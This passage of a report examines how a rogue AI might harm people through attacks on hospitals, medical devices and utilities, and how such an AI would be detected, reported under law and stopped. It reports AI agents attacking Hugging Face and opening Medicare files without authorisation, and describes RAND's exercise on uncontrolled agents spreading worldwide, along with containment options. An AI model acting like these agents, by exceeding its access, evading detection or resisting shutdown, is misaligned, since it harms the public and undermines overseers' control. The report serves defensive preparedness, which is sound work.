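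In June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The trust did not say that the patient would have survived with a prompt result, and the public evidence doesn't show that the attack was the decisive cause.

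In a similar case in 2020, ransomware forced a Düsseldorf hospital to close its emergency department, so an ambulance took a critically ill woman to a hospital in Wuppertal, about 30 km away. Doctors began treating her about an hour late, and she died. German prosecutors investigated but could not prove that the delay had caused her death.

The criminals in London wanted money and probably knew nothing about the patient who died. A rogue AI could also cause a death like this without choosing a victim or understanding medicine.

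### How hospitals keep treating patients

A prepared hospital can switch to paper within minutes or hours. Staff write prescriptions and test requests on printed forms, and runners carry results from the laboratory to the wards. Some hospitals keep a recent copy of patients' medicine and allergy records on computers that work without the main network. Paper is slower, so managers usually postpone planned operations to free staff for urgent cases.

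The hospital may also divert ambulances to other hospitals. In Neprash and colleagues' study, patient numbers fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of an attack. Diversion works well when only one hospital is in trouble. If one of a city's five equally busy emergency departments closes, each of the others receives 25 per cent more patients, but if three close, the remaining two each receive two and a half times their normal number.

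Several hospitals may close at once if they share a supplier, as the London hospitals shared a laboratory. Diverting patients to other hospitals would also be less useful if an AI could attack many targets at the same time. Hospitals therefore need an agreement with a laboratory that uses different computer systems, as well as agreements with neighbouring hospitals.

Restoring the computers takes much longer than switching to paper. Patient numbers at the American hospitals recovered within three weeks, but Synnovis needed months to restore all its services. Ireland's public health service needed about four months to recover all its servers after an attack in May 2021. Backups that an intruder can't reach shorten the work, but staff still have to check that each system is clean before they reconnect it.

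### Pacemakers and insulin pumps

There is no publicly documented case of anyone injuring a patient by hacking an implanted or wearable medical device, but researchers have found security weaknesses in such devices. In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers over security weaknesses. Patients kept their implants, and clinic staff installed new software in about three minutes. In 2019, the FDA warned patients about some older Medtronic insulin pumps, which the company offered to replace because it couldn't update them adequately.

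A security update to a pacemaker can be dangerous for a patient whose heartbeat depends on it. About 0.003 per cent of devices stopped working completely in the manufacturer's earlier updates. At that rate, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have disabled about 14. The FDA advised patients to discuss the risks with their doctors and did not recommend removing the implants.

An implant's short radio range is its main protection against a distant attacker. Implants usually communicate over a few centimetres to a few metres, so an AI on a remote server would need to control something close to the patient, such as a phone or a bedside monitor. Bedside monitors for pacemakers typically collect data and send it to the clinic but can't change the treatment. Someone carrying a radio transmitter could reach only nearby patients, whereas one attack on a laboratory can affect a whole city.

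Devices also have built-in limits. Pacemakers commonly contain a circuit that restricts how fast they can drive the heart, even if the software fails. Insulin pumps limit doses too, but often through software. However, a wearer who notices a problem can remove the pump, and a separate glucose meter can reveal a fault that the pump doesn't report.

Short wireless range protects a medical device less when the device connects to a phone app, because the phone is both close to the patient and connected to the internet. In 2024 the FDA reported 224 injuries linked to a faulty app that made some insulin pumps shut down earlier than expected. Nobody had attacked the pumps, and the FDA knew of no deaths. Patients were harmed because the pumps stopped supplying insulin, so a limit on the maximum dose would not have helped. They needed an alarm on the pump itself and another way to take insulin.

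Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security weaknesses. A pacemaker can stay in a patient's chest for ten years or more, so many people will still rely on older models well into the 2030s.

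## How quickly an attack by an AI could be detected and stopped

Staff can often make equipment safe within minutes or hours, but it can take weeks to discover that an AI system was responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the attackers of Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent opened files at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August. Stopping an AI that had copied itself to servers around the world might take much longer, and nobody has a proven way to do it.

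### Three clocks

After a rogue AI attacks a machine, defenders have to make the equipment safe, establish that an AI is responsible, and stop the AI itself. Each of these can take a different amount of time.

Whether the first victims get hurt depends only on how quickly someone stops the physical danger, which can happen before anyone knows its cause. The technician who shut the failed gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley after 33 minutes didn't need to know why the pressure had risen. In Braham, staff restarted the water plant within about 90 minutes, but months later US officials still had not published proof of who had stopped it.

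The time it takes to identify and stop a rogue AI determines how many more attacks follow. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the AI attacks a new utility every eight hours, investigators take nine days to identify it, and stopping it takes another five. It would attack 42 utilities in those 14 days. If one utility in ten failed to make its equipment safe in time, about four of the attacks would hurt someone. Identifying and stopping the AI in seven days would cut that to about two. Halving the share of utilities that fail would have the same effect, and a country could do that without knowing who the attacker is.

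Some systems leave very little time between a failure and the harm it causes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), draws on Charles Perrow's study of accidents in complex technology. When the parts of a system are tightly coupled, a failure in one part quickly affects the next, and an error may spread before staff understand it. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, because they act quickly inside systems that are already complex. A full water tower makes the coupling looser by keeping taps running for a while after a pump stops, which is why Braham had time to recover.

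### Isolation in stages

On 28 July 2026, two days after the attacks on Minnesota's waterworks began, Australia's cybersecurity agency published a guide to isolating vital equipment. The timing was a coincidence, because the agency had already spent 12 months consulting industry. CISA (2026) announced the guide, part of the CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify programme, as a joint publication with the FBI and other partners.

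Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises a utility to first list the smallest set of equipment that can deliver its essential service. The utility then identifies which customers most need that service and how much they require. For example, a waterworks might decide that it must supply a hospital but can let a car wash close. Next, staff record every connection between the vital equipment and anything else, and build points where they can cut those connections.

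The utility doesn't have to make all the cuts at once. The guide gives the example of a fictional electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five steps:

1. It stops staff who work from home from reaching the control equipment.
2. It stops remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts every link between the control equipment and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control equipment.
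5. It isolates the vital equipment completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step, so staff don't have to debate it during an attack. The first steps cause little disruption and close some of the routes an intruder might use. Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the agency, described full isolation as "probably the last measure of resilience", according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. The company can take every step without knowing whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an AI.

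Isolation can fail because of overlooked connections. If operators log in to the control room through a server in the office network, cutting off the office could lock them out. Control equipment may also get its time signal or backups from outside. The agency therefore recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since a test of one system may miss some of these dependencies. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* also urges water utilities to keep a paper copy of the plan.

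Isolation doesn't undo changes that an intruder has already made, some of which might take effect only later. The first version of the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) therefore advises operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely from tested offline backups and spare parts.

Isolated equipment stops receiving security updates, and outside specialists can no longer monitor it for signs of trouble. Staff have to carry data in and out on USB sticks, which can be infected, and the computer that checks the sticks may be out of date. Some utilities can't fully isolate themselves because their sites are far apart and communicate over a telephone company's lines. The guide recommends that they encrypt that traffic and treat the telephone company's network as hostile.

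### How long a utility can run by hand

Australia wants operators to be able to work in isolation for three months. In the United States, CISA advises operators to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to assume that suppliers and internet connections will be unreliable in a conflict, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Hutchison told iTnews that the three-month figure is meant to force companies to plan. A company can disconnect its billing system for a week or two without much damage, but three months without sending bills would hurt its business. That is a good reason to set a demanding target, but it doesn't show that utilities can meet it.

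Staffing is likely to be the hardest part. The Australian Signals Directorate says that staffing levels may make complete isolation difficult at first, but gives no numbers. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A plant that needs two people on duty to run by hand therefore needs at least nine employees, even if nobody falls ill. With only four, each would have to work 84 hours a week. They might manage that for a week, but are unlikely to manage it for 13 weeks. The understaffed treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, would have the same difficulty.

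Supplies would run short too. A waterworks that stores 30 days' worth of treatment chemicals needs at least two deliveries to last 90 days. In a national emergency, neighbouring waterworks would compete for the same deliveries, generator fuel and repair contractors. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to check in advance whether their contracts give them priority. Larger tanks may help more, because priority doesn't increase the total supply.

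Drills can show how long a plant would last in practice. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, CISA recommends practising the switch to manual operation as well as planning it. Engineers isolated substations by hand during Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, but iTnews notes that they were improvising. Utilities elsewhere have time to prepare but may lack the money. The Australian agency has no power to enforce its advice, and Hutchison accepts that some companies will have to pay to redesign their systems.

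### How long identification took in 2026

The second clock ran much longer than the first in all three cases below. The table includes the attack on French supermarkets for comparison, because the authorities blame human hackers for it.

| Incident | Date of the act | Responsible party identified | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
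| An OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days |
| Hackers overheat French freezers | 11 October | 9 November | 29 days |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. In the Medicare case, the Australian government did not hear about the incident until 10 September, 84 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

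Neither OpenAI case involved physical equipment, and an attack that killed people would attract far more investigators. But OpenAI was running the agents itself and could examine its own records. If an AI had copied itself to rented servers, there might be no company with a full record of what it had done, and identifying it could take longer than nine days.

Investigators would also have to distinguish a rogue AI from a person using AI. Code written by a language model wouldn't be enough to show that an AI had acted on its own, because human attackers used such code in Monterrey and against Siemens controllers. The best evidence would be a record of the instructions the AI had received.

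Responders might not act quickly even after correctly identifying an attack by an AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

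### Deadlines for reporting an incident

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, but the deadlines differ.

| Place | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
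| European Union | AI Act and its code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in days are in the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. The Act also sets reporting deadlines for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as controlling water or electricity supplies, but lawmakers have postponed the duties for those systems until at least December 2027.

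California has the strictest deadline for reporting an attack on a waterworks, 24 hours, but it applies only if the developer realises that lives are in danger. New York's 72-hour rule is the simplest, because the developer doesn't have to decide how serious the harm is to know which deadline applies. The European timetable sets a shorter deadline for reporting disrupted infrastructure than for reporting a death, which makes sense if a quick report could still prevent deaths.

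All these deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so they would not have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI did not know about the Medicare files. A report on 10 September would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August, and would have missed a 72-hour limit in any case.

The Medicare incident may not have been reportable under California's law. The law requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an agent got into a waterworks and changed nothing, the intrusion might therefore go unreported, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage. Reports go to public authorities, who would still have to pass the warning on to the utility.

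### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

An exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, showed how much the second clock matters to a government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published that October, describes the exercise. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each two-hour run had different participants. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

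In the first half, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. There were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks. A government can't easily prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could be disastrous. Fear of further attacks made participants more willing to act aggressively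 before they knew who was responsible.

Participants proposed some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures don't start a war if the first suspicion is wrong.

The second half was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading through computer systems around the world and taking control of factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives. In all four runs, participants now wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

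The participants lacked much of what they needed to carry out these plans. They had no detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk and no reliable way to shut down only the dangerous machines. The companies that make and operate those machines would have to help, and some of those companies are abroad. The government also couldn't analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly without help from AI companies. In one run, participants realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections they would use to organise the response.

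Participants also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because RAND had written the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want but not have. Its timeline may also have been optimistic, since participants got a definite answer after a week, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise agents it was running itself.

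### Stopping the AI

Ways to stop an AI differ greatly in how much they would harm everyone else. The least harmful ones work only if people still know where the AI is running.

| Measure | What it depends on | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the AI's access to accounts and servers | The company that controls them cooperates | Some customers lose a service |
| Shutting down a data centre | Investigators know where the AI is running | Everyone else who uses the data centre loses service |
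| Cutting off a utility's or region's network | The AI is sending commands from outside | Manual operation, or lost calls and payments across a region |
| Releasing another AI to hunt it | The hunter is strong enough and stays under control | A possible second rogue AI |
| Shutting down the global internet | Many countries and companies act together | Severe harm to the economy and essential services |
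| Setting off nuclear weapons in space | Their pulse disables the AI's hardware | Massive damage to power grids, and a risk of nuclear war |

If a developer runs a model on its own servers and can find the rogue agent's session, it can stop the agent by ending that session. Otherwise, it may have to switch off the whole model, which would also affect customers who depend on it, including any utility that uses it for defence. Neither step would stop a copy that already runs on someone else's computers.

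If investigators knew only that the AI was in one of 20 data centres, they might have to shut down all 20, and some of the other 19 might hold hospital records or run payment systems. Locating the AI faster would therefore let them stop it sooner and with less disruption. Cutting the mains supply may not be enough to shut down a data centre, because data centres usually have backup generators.

Cutting off a region's networks to contain an AI could cause the same problems as a large telecommunications outage. On 8 July 2026, a nationwide failure at the Australian telecommunications company Telstra interrupted calls and data for millions of people, according to iTnews. It also affected emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in the state of Victoria. Authorities who cut off a region would therefore need another way for people to call an ambulance.

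The best study of the more extreme measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by one of the RAND researchers who wrote about hijacked robots. It considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival. It deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though it describes them as likely critical parts of an overall strategy. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore apply to a global catastrophe, not to an AI that has attacked one town from one data centre.

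A complete internet shutdown is probably impossible. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, as well as satellite links and many private connections. More than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Cutting the busiest routes would slow an AI's spread, but a capable system might find others. Vermeer points out that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet.

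Detonating nuclear weapons in space is an even worse option. The electromagnetic pulse could disable computers, but buildings shield the equipment inside them, and nobody can predict how many computers would fail. An AI with protected hardware and backups might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers this at most a last resort against a threat to human survival, so it would not be a reasonable response to a few injuries.

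An AI built to fight the rogue one would do less damage to infrastructure. Vermeer discusses a program that would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and another that would hunt and delete the rogue AI. Both ideas are speculative. Tight human control might leave the hunter program too restricted to win, but giving it more freedom might make it dangerous too. Its operators could give it whole data centres, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power from scattered machines.

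Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Vermeer recommends that governments and companies coordinate before a crisis to allow fast local and national responses instead of drastic action by one country. For example, they could agree on who may order a data centre to shut down and how its operator will verify the order. Without such an agreement, the operator might spend hours checking whether the order came from the AI.
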